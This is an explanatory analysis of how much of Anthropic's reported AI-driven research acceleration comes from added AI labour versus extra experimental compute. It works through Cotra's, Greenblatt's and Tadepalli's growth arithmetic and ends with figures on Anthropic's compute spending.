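If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each grows fourfold in a normal year, for a total of 16-fold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 256-fold (16 × 16) in a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 64-fold (4 × 4 × 4), which is three times their usual pace.

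Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, tripling the pace with labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, inferred from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 that coding agents had made each researcher more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. His result is compatible with a tenfold gain but falls far short of showing one.

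Cotra's calculation assumes experimental compute grew at its usual pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues it probably grew faster. If AI lets researchers produce three times as many ideas worth testing, a sensible company will buy more compute to test them. He uses Greenblatt's more recent formula, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

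Under this formula, tripling the pace of software progress would take about seven times as much labour if experimental compute stayed fixed, but only three times as much if compute also tripled. In the second case, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. If METR's 80 per cent is split the same way, AI labour accounts for 44 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration and added compute for 36 per cent.

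METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can run many more experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. But Tadepalli inferred Anthropic's spending on experiments rather than measuring it. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, the company would have added fewer of them, and AI labour would account for more of the speed-up. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, METR's 80 per cent would be right only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The same summary reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that ideas and compute still held the work back, but code no longer did.

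Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting compute allocation and the share of research that AI performs. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

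The division between labour and compute matters a great deal when hardware is fixed. In the example where labour and experimental compute both triple, software progress becomes three times as fast. Without the additional compute, it would be only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. A complete halt in chip supply would slow progress further, since it would also remove the growth in compute that Anthropic gets in an ordinary year.

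Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending has been rising about fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it was studying a company that could keep buying chips.
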